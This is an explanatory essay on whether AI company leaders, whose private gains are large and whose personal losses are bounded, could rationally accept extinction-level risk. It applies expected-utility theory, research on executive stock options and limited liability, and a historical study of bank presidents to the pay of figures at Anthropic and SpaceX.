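# Convex private payoffs and bounded personal loss in high-stakes AI bets

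## How a person can gain more from a gamble than they can lose

A convex payoff rises faster with good outcomes than it falls with bad ones. Someone with a convex payoff does better on average when the range of possible outcomes widens, even if the average outcome stays the same. Economists mostly use the idea in finance and in the study of executive pay, but it also underlies an argument about advanced AI. A person who leads AI development may win extraordinary wealth and power but can lose at most their fortune and their life, so, the argument goes, they can rationally accept a risk of catastrophe that is too high for everyone else.

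The decision-maker in this argument heads an AI company and must decide whether to go ahead with a new system that is nearly ready. The system may bring a vast prize, or it may kill everyone, including the decision-maker. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) puts Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, in this position, deciding whether to release GPT-5. Häggström compares him with a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of a crash that kills everyone in the car, and any sane passenger would decline. The driver would die in the crash too, though, and would save only the same five minutes as the passengers. To match the argument about AI, the example needs a private reward for the driver, such as ten million dollars if the car gets across.

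### Expected value and expected utility

The expected value of a gamble is the average of its possible money outcomes, each weighted by its probability. A lottery ticket with an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing has an expected value of 10,000 ducats. Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738 that it makes sense for a rich man to buy this ticket for 9,000 ducats, but not for a pauper, because a further ducat is worth less to a person who already has many. The example appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, which defines expected utility as the same kind of average with utilities in place of money:

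EU(A) = Σ P(o if A) × U(o)

Here A is an act, o stands for each of its possible outcomes, P is the probability of that outcome if the person chooses A, and U measures how strongly the person prefers it.

Bernoulli's buyers have concave utility, meaning that each further unit of wealth adds less wellbeing than the last. Concave utility makes people risk-averse, so they prefer a sure sum to a gamble with the same average payoff. If utility is the logarithm of wealth, the ticket is worth 9,000 ducats only to someone who owns more than 49,500.

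What a person should choose depends on how much they prefer one outcome to another, as well as on how they rank the outcomes. A walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60% might assign a utility of 0 to getting wet, 5 to staying dry with the umbrella, and 10 to walking dry without it. Carrying the umbrella then has the higher expected utility, 5 against 4. If the utilities were 2, 4 and 8, the ranking would be the same, but leaving the umbrella at home would have the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4. An AI leader who ranks winning above carrying on as before, and carrying on above dying, has the same ranking as nearly anyone else. Their risk cutoff, the highest probability of extinction at which they still prefer to take the gamble, is determined by how far winning lies above ordinary life compared with how far death lies below it.

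### A manager with an option

An option is a right, without any obligation, to buy something at a fixed price. Suppose a manager holds an option to buy a firm at 100. If the firm is worth more than 100, the manager buys it and keeps the difference. If it is worth less, the manager lets the option lapse and pays nothing. The manager must choose between a safe project, which leaves the firm worth exactly 100, and a gamble, which leaves it worth 180 or 0 with equal chance.

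| | Value of the firm | Manager receives | Other owners keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe project | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Gamble succeeds | 180 | 80 | 100 |
| Gamble fails | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gamble, on average | 90 | 40 | 50 |

The gamble destroys 10 of value on average, yet the manager gains 40 from it. The other owners lose 50, which is the 10 that disappears plus the 40 that moves to the manager. The conflict can also arise at odds other than even. For the firm as a whole, the gamble is better than the safe project only if the chance of success is above 100/180, or about 56%. The manager prefers the gamble at any chance above zero, because the safe project pays the manager nothing.

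The shape of the manager's pay, the manager's taste for risk, and the limit on what the manager can lose are different things that are easy to confuse. The contract sets the shape of the pay. The manager receives nothing if the firm is worth 100 or less, and above 100 the pay rises with the firm's value. This makes the pay convex, which is why the average payment is 40 even though the manager would receive nothing if the firm were worth its average value of 90.

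A person's taste for risk is separate from the shape of their payoff. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), an entry on rivals to expected utility theory, explains that in that theory people seek risk if their utility is convex, meaning that each further unit of money is worth more to them than the last. Some people may have convex utility, but the argument about AI does not depend on them. Even a risk-averse manager would take the gamble in the table, because it can never leave them worse off than the safe project. Risk aversion can change the choice once the manager has something to lose. With savings of 5 and a salary of 20 that disappears if the firm fails, the manager would have 25 after the safe project and either 105 or 5 after the gamble, which is 55 on average. If their utility is logarithmic, they value the gamble the same as a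 sure 22.9, so they turn it down. Their payoff is as convex as before, but their concave utility outweighs it.

The utility curve may not capture another kind of caution. Imagine two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup for certain to an even chance of two cups or none. One cannot tolerate a second cup, while the other would enjoy it as much as the first but does not want to risk having none. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility, a person may give better outcomes less weight than their probability alone would. For instance, someone who squares the probability of the better outcome treats a 90% chance of winning as 81%, and so gives a 10% chance of death the weight that a 19% chance would have in the ordinary calculation. Philosophers dispute whether such preferences are rational. If they are, an AI leader could value every extra dollar equally and still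 rationally refuse a gamble with a high expected utility.

A limit on losses does not by itself make anyone want risk. Someone who has lent the firm 100 can lose no more than 100, but also gets back no more than 100 (leaving interest aside) however well the firm does, so they have reason to oppose the gamble. A payoff can also be convex without a limit on losses. A contract might pay the manager 2 for every unit of value above 100 and charge them 1 for every unit below. The gamble would then bring them 160 or cost them 100, an average gain of 30, with a real chance of ruin.

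### The legal floor and the biological floor

Law and biology both limit how much an AI leader can personally lose. Under limited liability, shareholders can lose only what they invested in a company, and even a person who owes damages in full can pay only what they own. If someone causes a disaster that kills eight billion people, themselves included, they personally lose no more than they would in a fatal car crash.

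Someone who falls to the legal floor is still alive and can earn again, while creditors and victims bear the remaining losses. At the biological floor, the person loses the fortune and every possible use for it. Extinction also makes the legal floor irrelevant, since no court or creditor survives to collect. An AI leader whose gamble fails dies, unlike the manager with the option, who is no poorer after a failed gamble than before it.

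A person may regard their own death as an enormous loss. The floor means only that their personal loss stops growing while the harm to others keeps growing. Whether it does stop depends on what the person fears. Someone who dreads outliving their children, or living under a hostile machine, can lose more than their own life.

### The argument in premises

With these notions in place, the argument has four premises and a conclusion.

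1. Winning brings the decision-maker an unprecedented private gain.
2. The decision-maker's worst personal loss has a limit, namely their fortune and their life.
3. Harm to other people counts for little or nothing in the choice.
4. The limited loss is small enough relative to the gain.

Therefore the decision-maker may rationally accept a risk of catastrophe that others should refuse.

The private gains so far are very large, but most are not unprecedented. After Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, each of its seven co-founders held stock worth about $20 billion, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*. Ray Dalio made about as much from a hedge fund, without any new technology. The co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave each with roughly $4 billion, but the pledge is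 not legally binding. Together they also control 50.1% of the shareholder votes. Elon Musk, whose businesses include an AI company, is a better example of an unprecedented gain. He became the first trillionaire in June 2026, when his rocket company SpaceX listed its shares, as Gulf News reported in *Elon Musk's $1 trillion fortune* (2026). But McCormick (2026), in *Elon Musk's trillion dollars aren't real*, points out that Musk could not sell his shares without collapsing their value, and that his fortune depends on bets that have yet to pay off. The unprecedented prize is therefore still mostly a forecast of what more advanced AI would bring to whoever controls it. People who already own billions also have more to lose than the manager in the example.

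The argument depends heavily on the premise about harm to others, which does not come from decision theory. Expected utility theory allows for unselfish preferences. It applies equally well to a person who would rather die than let their child die. Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, suggested giving each person several rankings of outcomes: one for narrow self-interest, one that adds sympathy for other people, and one for commitments that may go against self-interest. The premise is plausible if the leader chooses by narrow self-interest, and much less plausible otherwise.

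However, the leader need not be indifferent to everyone else. Katja Grace's *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (AI Impacts, 2022) describes a person who cares a good deal about humanity and can either deploy the largest AI model to date or call the project off. They think there is a 1% chance that the model is the dangerous one, and they value the future of humanity less than ten times as much as their own career. To them, a 1% risk to humanity is less bad than losing a tenth of their career, and calling off the project would be a bigger loss than that, so they go ahead. Grace adds that the expected harm from deploying looks smaller still to someone who believes a competitor would deploy a similar system anyway, since stopping would then remove only part of the risk.

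Whether others should refuse the same risk depends on how much of the gain is private. If success made everyone healthier and richer, everyone would have some reason to gamble. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% chance of extinction from continued AI development, partly because AI might protect humanity from other dangers. He calls this risk cutoff his "Faust parameter". The argument requires only that the leader's cutoff be higher than other people's. A large private prize on top of the shared benefits would raise the leader's cutoff, provided the leader still wants more wealth and power.

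A cruder argument often circulates with this one. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a cynical explanation of the AI race, in which developers think somebody will build the lethal system regardless, so they might as well get rich before they die. On this account, they get the money before the catastrophe, and their own choices hardly change the odds. In the four-premise argument, a leader's choice does change the odds, and the largest part of the prize comes only if there is no catastrophe. The supplement considers the cynical account somewhat overdone and puts more weight on optimism, familiarity with extreme risks, and people not quite believing their own warnings. That may well be right about the psychology, but it would not refute the four premises, which concern what a person could consistently choose, not why anyone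 chose it.

### What "rationally" means here

In this argument, a rational choice is one that fits the person's own aims and beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* calls this a "minimal account of rationality", because it leaves open which values are appropriate and which beliefs are reasonable. Calling a choice rational in this sense does not mean approving of it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes a madman whose strongest desire is to start a nuclear war and who knows that pressing a certain button will do it. If he presses the button, his action fits his desire. Whether he *ought* to press it depends on where reasons come from. He ought to if all reasons derive from a person's desires, and presumably ought not to if they derive from what is actually valuable. David Hume wrote that it is not contrary to reason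 to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratch on one's finger, because he thought that reason deals in truth and falsehood and that a preference can be neither true nor false. He was not recommending the preference. Häggström concludes that the leading AI companies are acting impermissibly, and warns that explaining their behaviour does not excuse it. One can accept both his verdict and the four premises.

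A coherent choice can also rest on a mistake about the facts. Someone who wants a gin and tonic and mixes one from a bottle of petrol they believe is gin is acting sensibly given that belief. Similarly, a leader may put the chance of catastrophe at 1% when the evidence supports 20%, and then choose consistently based on the wrong number. As Häggström notes, nobody has a reliable estimate of that probability for a new AI model, and that includes the person deciding whether to release it.

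## Whether stock options make executives take more risk

Executives usually have something to lose, unlike the manager in the earlier example, whose option paid nothing unless the firm's value rose. Most already own shares in their company, and many hold options that would pay well even if the share price stayed the same. Giving them more options increases both what they can gain and what they can lose from a risky project, so we cannot tell from theory alone whether the options make them take more risk or less.

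An executive's stock option lets them buy a share at a fixed price, called the strike. Companies usually set the strike at the share price on the day they grant the option, which makes the option "at the money". If the share price later rises above the strike, the option is "in the money", and the executive can buy the share for less than it is worth.

### Convexity, magnification and translation

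Suppose an executive has logarithmic utility, savings of 10 outside the company, and one option on a share that trades at 100. A risky project would move the share price to 50 or 150 with equal probability. The average stays at 100, so a shareholder who cared only about the average would be indifferent to the project.

If the strike is 100, the executive has 10 without the project and either 10 or 60 with it, so they accept it. If the strike is 10, the option is already worth 90, so the executive has 100 without the project and either 50 or 150 with it. They value that gamble the same as a certain 86.6, so they reject the project. They switch from rejecting to accepting it at a strike of about 82. The table compares other holdings.

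| Savings and holdings | Wealth without the project | Wealth with the project | Sure sum of equal value | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, one option, strike 100 | 10 | 10 or 60 | 24.5 | Accept |
| 10, one option, strike 90 | 20 | 10 or 70 | 26.5 | Accept |
| 10, five options, strike 90 | 60 | 10 or 310 | 55.7 | Refuse |
| 1,000, five options, strike 90 | 1,050 | 1,000 or 1,300 | 1,140 | Accept |
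| 10, one option, strike 10 | 100 | 50 or 150 | 86.6 | Refuse |
| 10, one share | 110 | 60 or 160 | 98.0 | Refuse |

In 2004 the financial economist Stephen Ross separated three effects that together explain choices like these. The familiar one is the convexity effect, in which a wider spread of share prices raises an option's average payoff.

The magnification effect usually works in the opposite direction. Options make the holder's wealth more sensitive to the share price, so a risk-averse holder may want the price to move less. With savings of 10 and a strike of 90, the executive accepts the project when holding one, two or three options, is indifferent at four, and refuses at five, even though each option is equally convex.

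The translation effect comes from the change in the holder's wealth. Pay moves a person to a different point on their utility curve, where they may be more or less averse to risk. An executive with savings of 1,000 accepts the project when given the same five options that made the executive with savings of 10 refuse it.

These effects can be written exactly for small gambles and a smooth pay schedule. Let f(x) be the executive's wealth when the share is worth x. Let A be their absolute risk aversion, which measures how sharply their utility curve bends at a given level of wealth (for logarithmic utility, it is 1 divided by wealth). Compared with someone whose wealth is simply x, the pay schedule changes the executive's risk aversion by the sum of three terms:

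- translation: A(f(x)) − A(x)
- magnification: A(f(x)) × (f′(x) − 1)
- convexity: −f″(x) / f′(x)

Here f′ is the amount by which wealth changes when the share price moves by one unit, and f″ is the rate at which that amount itself grows. Convex pay makes the convexity term negative, which lowers risk aversion, but the other terms can outweigh it. Ross showed that no pay schedule makes every expected-utility maximiser less risk-averse. For managers with most of their wealth in one company, heavy option pay might even increase caution, a possibility that Billings, Moon and colleagues (2019) take up in *Can Employee Stock Options Contribute to Less Risk-Taking?*

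### Delta and vega

Researchers describe an executive's holdings with two numbers, delta and vega. Delta is how much the value of the holdings changes when the share price changes by 1%. Vega is how much that value changes when the share's volatility, the yearly standard deviation of its returns, changes by 0.01 (from 0.29 to 0.30, say). Ordinary shares have a delta but practically no vega, while at-the-money options have both.

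A higher vega with the same delta can only encourage risk-taking. Most of the older studies estimated this relation and found that firms whose executives had a high vega were also more volatile. But Shue and Townsend (2017), in *How do Quasi-Random Option Grants Affect CEO Risk-Taking?*, point out that company boards rarely set vega alone. They decide how many options to grant, and more options raise both delta and vega. Theory does not settle whether granting more options increases risk-taking.

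Shareholders may have good reason to want some convexity. A chief executive with most of their wealth in one company may turn down risky projects that would be good for shareholders, who can spread their money across many companies. *How Important are Risk-Taking Incentives in Executive Compensation?* models this problem and fits the model to data on 1,707 CEOs. The best contract in the model protects the CEO from losses after bad outcomes, is convex for middling outcomes, and is concave for good ones. So an executive who takes more risk because of their options may be doing what shareholders wanted.

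### Evidence from the timing of option grants

A correlation between vega and volatility does not show which causes which, because a board that expects a risky period may choose a different pay package in response. To get around this, Shue and Townsend used the fact that many firms set option grants for more than one year at a time, most often two. Their data cover chief executives of the 1,500 companies in a broad US share index from 1992 to 2010.

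Some of these executives received options worth the same amount each year until the end of the cycle, when the value usually jumped. Shue and Townsend predicted the date of the next jump from the length of the executive's previous cycle. An executive whose cycles began in 1990 and 1992 should start another in 1994, whatever the firm is doing. In the predicted years, the value of new options rose by about 15% more than in other years. Volatility rose too, and the estimates imply that 10% more options raise it by about 3.8%.

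Other executives received the same number of options each year. Their new grants were worth more whenever the share price had risen, because an at-the-money option is worth more at a higher share price. In one illustration, an executive receives 28,128 options worth $1 million, and the share price then rises by 20%. The next grant of 28,128 options is worth $1.2 million, while an executive on a fixed-value plan gets fewer options, still worth $1 million. Shue and Townsend compared how the two groups responded to their industry's returns, which no single executive controls. Across both methods, a 10% increase in options raised volatility by 2.8–4.2%.

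The agreement matters because the two methods could go wrong in different ways. The first would give a wrong result if pay cycles coincided with another cycle in the firm, such as product launches. Shue and Townsend found no sign of that, and among the years when option pay was predicted to rise, volatility rose significantly only in those when it did. The second would give a wrong result if the two groups of firms reacted differently to industry returns for reasons unrelated to pay, but the firms reacted much alike in years when their executives were on neither kind of plan.

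It is less clear that the executives made the underlying business riskier. Shue and Townsend attribute the extra volatility largely to debt, although by their calculation debt accounts for a little under half of it. Borrowing makes shares more volatile even if the company's projects don't change, because lenders must be paid first and shareholders absorb the swings in what remains. The estimated effects on investment were too imprecise to distinguish from zero. In finance and high technology, where executives may have more ways to change risk, the effect on volatility was about twice as large as elsewhere, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

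New options had three to five times as much effect when they made up a large share of an executive's options as when they made up a small share. An executive who already holds many options has less reason to respond to a new grant. The volatility of large public companies stayed roughly stable while option pay boomed and then declined, so other influences on risk must have been at least as important.

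### The accounting change of 2005

Before December 2005, American companies could report an option's cost as the gap between the share price and the strike price on the day of the grant. This gap is zero for an option granted at the money, so such options appeared to cost nothing. A new accounting standard, FAS 123R, then made companies report options' fair value, and they promptly granted fewer options. *Stock options and managerial incentives for risk taking* (Hayes, Lemmon and Qiu, 2012) uses this change to test whether firms became safer when their executives' pay became less convex.

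Hayes and colleagues found little evidence that firms took less risk. Options' share of chief executives' pay fell by about 17 percentage points, and vega fell significantly. Delta changed much less, because companies replaced the options with bonuses, long-term awards and restricted stock, meaning shares that an executive receives or can sell only after a waiting period. The firms' investment, borrowing and overall risk did not show a similar decline. The firms that cut options most were those facing the largest accounting charges, and the cuts were generally unrelated to how much a firm stood to gain from risk-taking. Hayes and colleagues concluded that favourable accounting had been an important reason for granting options.

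Tax rules have also shaped option pay. The United States stopped letting companies deduct executive pay above $1 million from their taxable income unless it was tied to performance. *The Million Dollar Rule, Executive Compensation, and Managerial Risk-Taking* (DeLisle, Gorry and colleagues, 2021) reports that this raised the share of pay that came from options and other incentives without changing the overall level of pay. Boards may therefore have granted convex pay without particularly wanting executives to take more risk, but options granted for tax reasons could still affect what executives do.

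The 2005 change is also an imperfect experiment. Shue and Townsend note that it applied to all firms at once, so there is no unaffected group for comparison, and that many of the shares companies granted in place of options had option-like payoffs. For instance, an executive might receive those shares only if the company met a performance target. The change was also expected, and over a hundred firms had begun voluntarily reporting the cost of options as early as 2002. The result counts against a very large effect of convexity, but I would not read it as showing that there is no effect.

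### What executives do when risk changes around them

Another approach is to compare how executives who already had convex pay and those who did not respond to an outside event. Low (2009), in *Managerial risk-taking behavior and equity-based compensation*, studied Delaware companies in the mid-1990s, when state law began giving them more protection against takeovers. Managers responded by lowering their firms' risk by 6%, which destroyed value for shareholders. The reduction was concentrated in firms whose chief executives had a low vega, where an earlier version of the study put it at more than 10%.

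The evidence closest to a catastrophe comes from companies whose workers were exposed to a chemical before the US government listed it as a known carcinogen. The listing suddenly raises these companies' risk of lawsuits and costly regulation. *CEO Compensation and Corporate Risk* (Gormley, Matsa and Milbourn, 2013) compared 143 exposed firms with 341 others in the same broad industries, using chemicals listed between 1985 and 2004. Before the listings, the shares of both groups were about equally volatile. Afterwards, the variance of the exposed firms' returns (the square of volatility) rose by about 60%.

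Boards reacted quickly, reducing both the delta and the vega of new pay in the three years after a listing. Over the same period, their chief executives exercised over $1 million more in options than executives elsewhere. This is direct evidence that risk affects pay, so a simple correlation between the two is weak evidence of how pay affects risk. But the options an executive already held changed slowly, so Gormley and colleagues could test whether pay set before the bad news affected the response to it.

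When an executive's vega was one standard deviation higher, the variance of their firm's returns rose 50% more. Executives with low vega did more to offset the new danger by cutting debt and research spending, building up cash, and buying unrelated businesses. Gormley and colleagues explain this with a model in which the bad news raises the firm's risk above the level a risk-averse executive wants. Reducing risk makes the executive more comfortable but lowers the average payout from convex pay, so executives with more convex pay gain less from reducing risk.

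In both settings, options mainly made executives less inclined to avoid risk. In the carcinogen study, the deadly hazard already existed, and convex pay reduced what executives did about it. Their position resembles that of an AI leader deciding how much to spend on reducing an inherited danger, but not that of one deciding whether to create the danger.

More caution was not always better for shareholders. In earlier work, Gormley and Matsa found that share prices fell when exposed firms announced they were buying unrelated businesses. Managers seemed to be protecting their own fortunes at shareholders' expense. When the risk is extinction, a manager's extra caution would also protect everyone outside the company, a benefit that the studies of option pay do not measure.

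### What AI leaders hold

Whether any of this applies to AI companies depends on how their leaders are paid. At Anthropic, the founders' wealth is overwhelmingly in ordinary shares. Gerut (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*, reports from the company's stock market filing that each of the seven has a stake of between 231 million and 244 million shares. Each stake includes 639,500 restricted stock units, which are promises of shares that vest after the listing, and 2,185,400 options that the founder can already exercise, which make up less than 1% of the stake.

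Further grants in 2026 do not change this much. In February, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president, each received about 1.4 million more options and 2.4 million more stock units, and in July another 537,000 units. The units pay out in instalments over several years, as long as the Amodeis stay at the company. If Anthropic were worth $2 trillion, the 2026 grants would be worth about $505 million to each of them, compared with a stake of around $30 billion. The founders' voting control does not make their pay convex because, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the special share that provides it carries no economic rights.

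Anthropic's stock options probably behave much like shares. The company's value has risen so fast that its share price is probably far above the strike price of options granted even a year or two ago. The stock and options the Amodeis received in 2025 had a reported value of about $13 million, and would be worth about $330 million if the company were worth $2 trillion. When the share price is that far above the strike price, an option's value rises and falls almost one for one with the share price, like the option with a strike of 10 in the table.

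The founders therefore have a very large delta and, relative to it, very little vega. With about $20 billion in shares, a founder gains or loses roughly $200 million when the price moves by 1%. Among the chief executives in the carcinogen study, the standard deviation of delta was about $2.2 million. A founder with logarithmic utility and everything in shares would accept an even chance of the price halving only if it would otherwise at least double, while a shareholder who cared only about the average outcome would accept the same risk for a 50% rise. By this reasoning, the founders' pay should make them more cautious about the share price than their own investors are. Their pledge to give most of the stock away reduces how much they would personally gain or lose, but it does not make the payoff convex.

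Elon Musk's pay is very different. Gerut reports that SpaceX gave Musk 1.3 billion restricted shares in two awards in the months before it went public. Both awards require the company to reach certain market values. One also requires a human colony on Mars, and the other requires data centres in space. Together, the awards could be worth $650 billion to $700 billion if Musk meets all the goals.

An award like this can be more convex than an ordinary option. Suppose the executive with savings of 10 has no option, but will receive a whole share if its price reaches 150. They have 10 without the risky project, and either 10 or 160 with it. The option with a strike of 100 would have left them with at most 60. Once they have the share, the incentive reverses. They would turn down another project that could move the price from 150 to either 100 or 200, because they already have 160 and an even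 chance of 110 or 210 is worth only 152 to them. A milestone encourages risk most before it is reached, when a safe course would probably miss it.

Musk also already has a fortune of more than $1 trillion, most of which could fall in value if a gamble went wrong. So even in his case, the contract alone does not settle whether he should want more risk, though it does give him a large convex reward that Anthropic's founders lack. The founders' pay mostly just rises and falls with the shares, so if their prospects are convex too, the reason must be how AI could change the company's value or who bears the losses.

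### Volatility and a small chance of catastrophe

The pay studies measure how much share prices move, which is a poor guide to how much risk of extinction an executive would accept. If a share has a volatility of 0.29, the median in the grant-timing study, adding a 1% yearly chance that the company is wiped out raises the standard deviation of the year's possible returns only slightly, to about 0.305. Volatility calculated from daily prices may not change at all in the 99 years out of 100 when the company survives. An executive could therefore take on a serious danger without it appearing in the data, and could also raise volatility a good deal by borrowing heavily, without endangering anyone outside the company.

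An option also protects its holder only against financial loss. Suppose a project will raise the share price from 100 to 110 if it succeeds and make the share worthless if it fails. An executive with savings of 10 and an option at a strike of 100 would take the project unless failure were certain, because they would end up with 20 if it succeeded and keep their 10 if it failed. An executive with the same savings and one share instead of the option would take it only if the chance of failure were below about 3.5%, assuming logarithmic utility. If failure means bankruptcy, this difference is due entirely to the form of their pay.

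If failure would also kill the option holder, their savings would no longer protect them. They would be risking their life for a gain of 10, and might well refuse the bet even if the chance of failure were far below 3.5%, however convex their pay.

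## Limited liability and losses that fall on others

Even ordinary shares work like options when a company owes enough money. Lenders have the first claim on what the company owns, and shareholders get whatever remains. If nothing remains, limited liability means that shareholders lose only what they invested, and lenders bear the rest of the loss. Shareholders may then gain from a gamble that makes the company worth less on average. Economists call it risk-shifting when someone takes a bigger risk because they keep the gains while others bear part of the losses. The founder of a heavily indebted AI company could therefore have a convex payoff without holding any stock options.

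### Gambling with borrowed money

Suppose a company has assets of 100 and owes 80. It can keep the assets as they are, or put them into a venture that has a 25% chance of leaving it with 240 and a 75% chance of leaving it with 20.

| | Value of the company | Shareholders receive | Creditors receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the assets | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Venture succeeds | 240 | 160 | 80 |
| Venture fails | 20 | 0 | 20 |
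| Venture, on average | 75 | 40 | 35 |

The venture destroys 25 of value on average, yet it doubles the shareholders' average payoff. The creditors lose 45 on average: the 25 destroyed plus 20 transferred to the shareholders. With a debt of 80, shareholders who care only about their average payoff want the venture if its chance of success is above 12.5%, whereas without debt the threshold would be about 36%.

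The classic account of this conflict is Jensen and Meckling's *Theory of the Firm* (1976). Shareholders in an indebted company in effect hold an option to buy it back from the creditors by repaying the debt, so the strike price in the example is 80. This option, like any other, is worth more when the possible outcomes are further apart. Jensen and Meckling compare the owner to a poker player who is using money borrowed at a fixed rate and can lose only a small stake of their own. They argue that this is why nobody will lend $100 million to a company whose owner has put in $10,000.

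Lenders can anticipate this danger, however. Suppose the owner has not yet borrowed, and offers to sell a promise to pay 80 later (leaving interest aside). Lenders will pay 80 for the promise if they trust the owner to keep the assets safe, but only 35 if they expect the venture. An owner who receives 35 and goes ahead has that cash plus shares worth 40, a total of 75 instead of 100. The owner therefore bears the whole loss of 25, and should be willing to pay up to 25 for a way to commit to the safe course. Loan agreements often provide this commitment by restricting dividends or further borrowing. But as Jensen and Meckling point out, an agreement that ruled out every harmful gamble would leave the lenders practically running the company.

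The conflict is also weak unless the company owes a lot. If the debt in the example were 8 instead of 80, the shareholders would have 92 if they kept the assets and an average of 67 if they took the venture, so they would refuse it. An AI developer whose shares are worth many times its debts has little reason to gamble at its lenders' expense, although long-term contracts for computing add to what it owes.

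The people an AI system might harm are in a weaker position than lenders. They have no agreement with the company and charge it no interest, and their claims could far exceed its value even if it had no debt.

### Harm larger than the company

A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the damages it causes. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed how this weakens the incentive to be careful. An injurer with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability the same as a $30,000 one, because they lose everything either way.

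Let x be what a company spends on care, p(x) the chance of an accident, h the harm an accident would do, and y the company's assets. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x) × h. A company that must pay for every accident it causes, and that cares only about its average total cost, minimises x + p(x) × min(h, y), where min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the assets.

Suppose a company worth $100 billion could cause an accident that does $10 trillion of harm. If it spends $1 billion on safety, the chance of an accident is 1%, and each doubling of that spending halves the chance. The table compares what the company would spend with what it should spend for accidents of different sizes.

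| Possible harm | Best spending for society | Resulting risk | Company's spending | Resulting risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25 billion | $0.5 billion | 2% | $0.5 billion | 2% |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | 1% | $1 billion | 1% |
| $1 trillion | $3.2 billion | 0.32% | $1 billion | 1% |
| $10 trillion | $10 billion | 0.1% | $1 billion | 1% |

The company takes no extra care as the possible harm grows beyond what it can pay. When the possible harm is $10 trillion, the company accepts ten times as much risk as it should. On average, it would pay $1 billion in damages for $100 billion of harm.

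The company also takes on projects that it should leave alone. Safety and damages cost it $2 billion on average if it goes ahead, so it accepts any project that will earn more than that. At the level of care the company chooses, the same project costs society $101 billion. In Shavell's example, an electric utility builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, because the utility itself has only $100 million to lose.

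A richer company would be more careful. One worth $2 trillion would spend about $4.5 billion on safety and reduce the risk to about 0.22%. So AI developers' high valuations give them a reason for caution that a small start-up lacks. But much of that value is expected future profit, which a disaster could wipe out before any court awarded damages. This incentive therefore depends on how much the company would still be worth after a disaster.

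The company's spending on safety also depends on the legal rule. The example so far assumes strict liability, under which the company pays for any accident it causes, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. If the law required $10 billion of safety spending, the company could escape liability by spending that much. A company worth $100 billion still wouldn't do so, because ignoring the rule costs it only $2 billion on average. One worth more than $2.5 trillion would, even though it could pay for only a quarter of the harm. Shavell proved more generally that a negligence rule can produce the right level of care even when the injurer's assets are smaller than the possible harm.

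However, a court can apply the negligence rule this way only if it knows how much care is adequate, and nobody knows how much safety work would be enough for advanced AI.

### New England bankers with less to lose

Few studies have directly tested whether people take more risk when they personally have less to lose, partly because people with more to lose usually differ in other ways. *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) addresses this problem using a natural experiment among New England bankers between 1867 and 1880.

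Bank shareholders at that time faced double liability. If a bank failed, they lost what they had invested and could owe its creditors up to the same amount again. Bank presidents were often large shareholders, with a median stake of 12% among those whose holdings are known. They received a flat salary, with no bonuses or options. Deposits were uninsured, so depositors had good reason to watch what their bank did.

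Traditionally, a husband took ownership of his wife's movable property when they married. His creditors could seize that property and claim the income from her land. Between 1844 and 1862, the six New England states passed laws that protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors, but only for couples who married after the change. The Massachusetts law took effect in May 1855. A bank president who had married there in 1854 could lose his wife's inheritance if his bank failed, but the inheritance would have been protected if they had married in 1856.

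The case of Elijah Drew, who founded the Eleventh Ward Bank in Boston in 1872, shows how this could work. His second wife, whom he had married after the law changed, inherited $250,000 in 1873. Drew's bank lent heavily to a borrower speculating on land in Texas, and paid dividends against the bank examiner's advice. When the borrower defaulted in 1877, depositors rushed to withdraw and the bank went into liquidation. The regulator had a claim of $140,000 against Drew but recovered nothing. Mrs Drew promised to support the bank, then withdrew the promise and claimed some of her husband's remaining assets.

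To see whether this was a general pattern, Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran matched bank records to marriage and census records in the working-paper version of the study (2018), covering 546 of the 687 presidents active before the financial panic of 1873. Most comparisons are between banks in the same county and year, and some also allow for the president's age and his age at first marriage.

Before the panic, banks whose presidents had married under the new laws had a higher ratio of loans and securities to capital, by about 0.096 against an average of 1.34. They were also slower to write off bad loans, often renewing them to avoid admitting a loss, and they made more loans that broke banking rules. Examiners found some of these loans only after the panic, when they looked more closely.

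The depression of 1873–1878 hit these banks harder than others. From 1877, their losses exceeded other banks' by about 5% of their 1873 capital. Their deposits fell by about 7% more than other banks' in the panic, and the gap reached 13% in 1877. By the end of the decade, their lending had fallen by about 8% more. The extra borrowing before the panic and the extra losses after it were greatest where the president's wife came from a relatively wealthy family, as one would expect if her protected property caused them.

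There is only weak evidence that riskier banks chose presidents who had married later. Larger and more indebted banks were slightly more likely to do so, but the difference was small and could have been due to chance. Future bankers also do not seem to have delayed their weddings to benefit from the laws. The effect on borrowing is only about half as large, and less certain, when comparing different presidents of the same bank, though few banks changed presidents.

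More risk need not be bad for everyone else. Bankers who feared losing everything might refuse to lend to promising but risky businesses, in which case less liability would help the local economy. To test this, Koudijs and colleagues checked which of about 1,000 manufacturers used steam engines, an expensive new technology, in 1870. Steam power was more common in counties with more bank capital, but the share of that capital in banks whose presidents had protected household wealth made no difference. Koudijs and colleagues call this evidence "only suggestive". It covers a single technology in a single year, and firms might have used the extra risky loans for something else.

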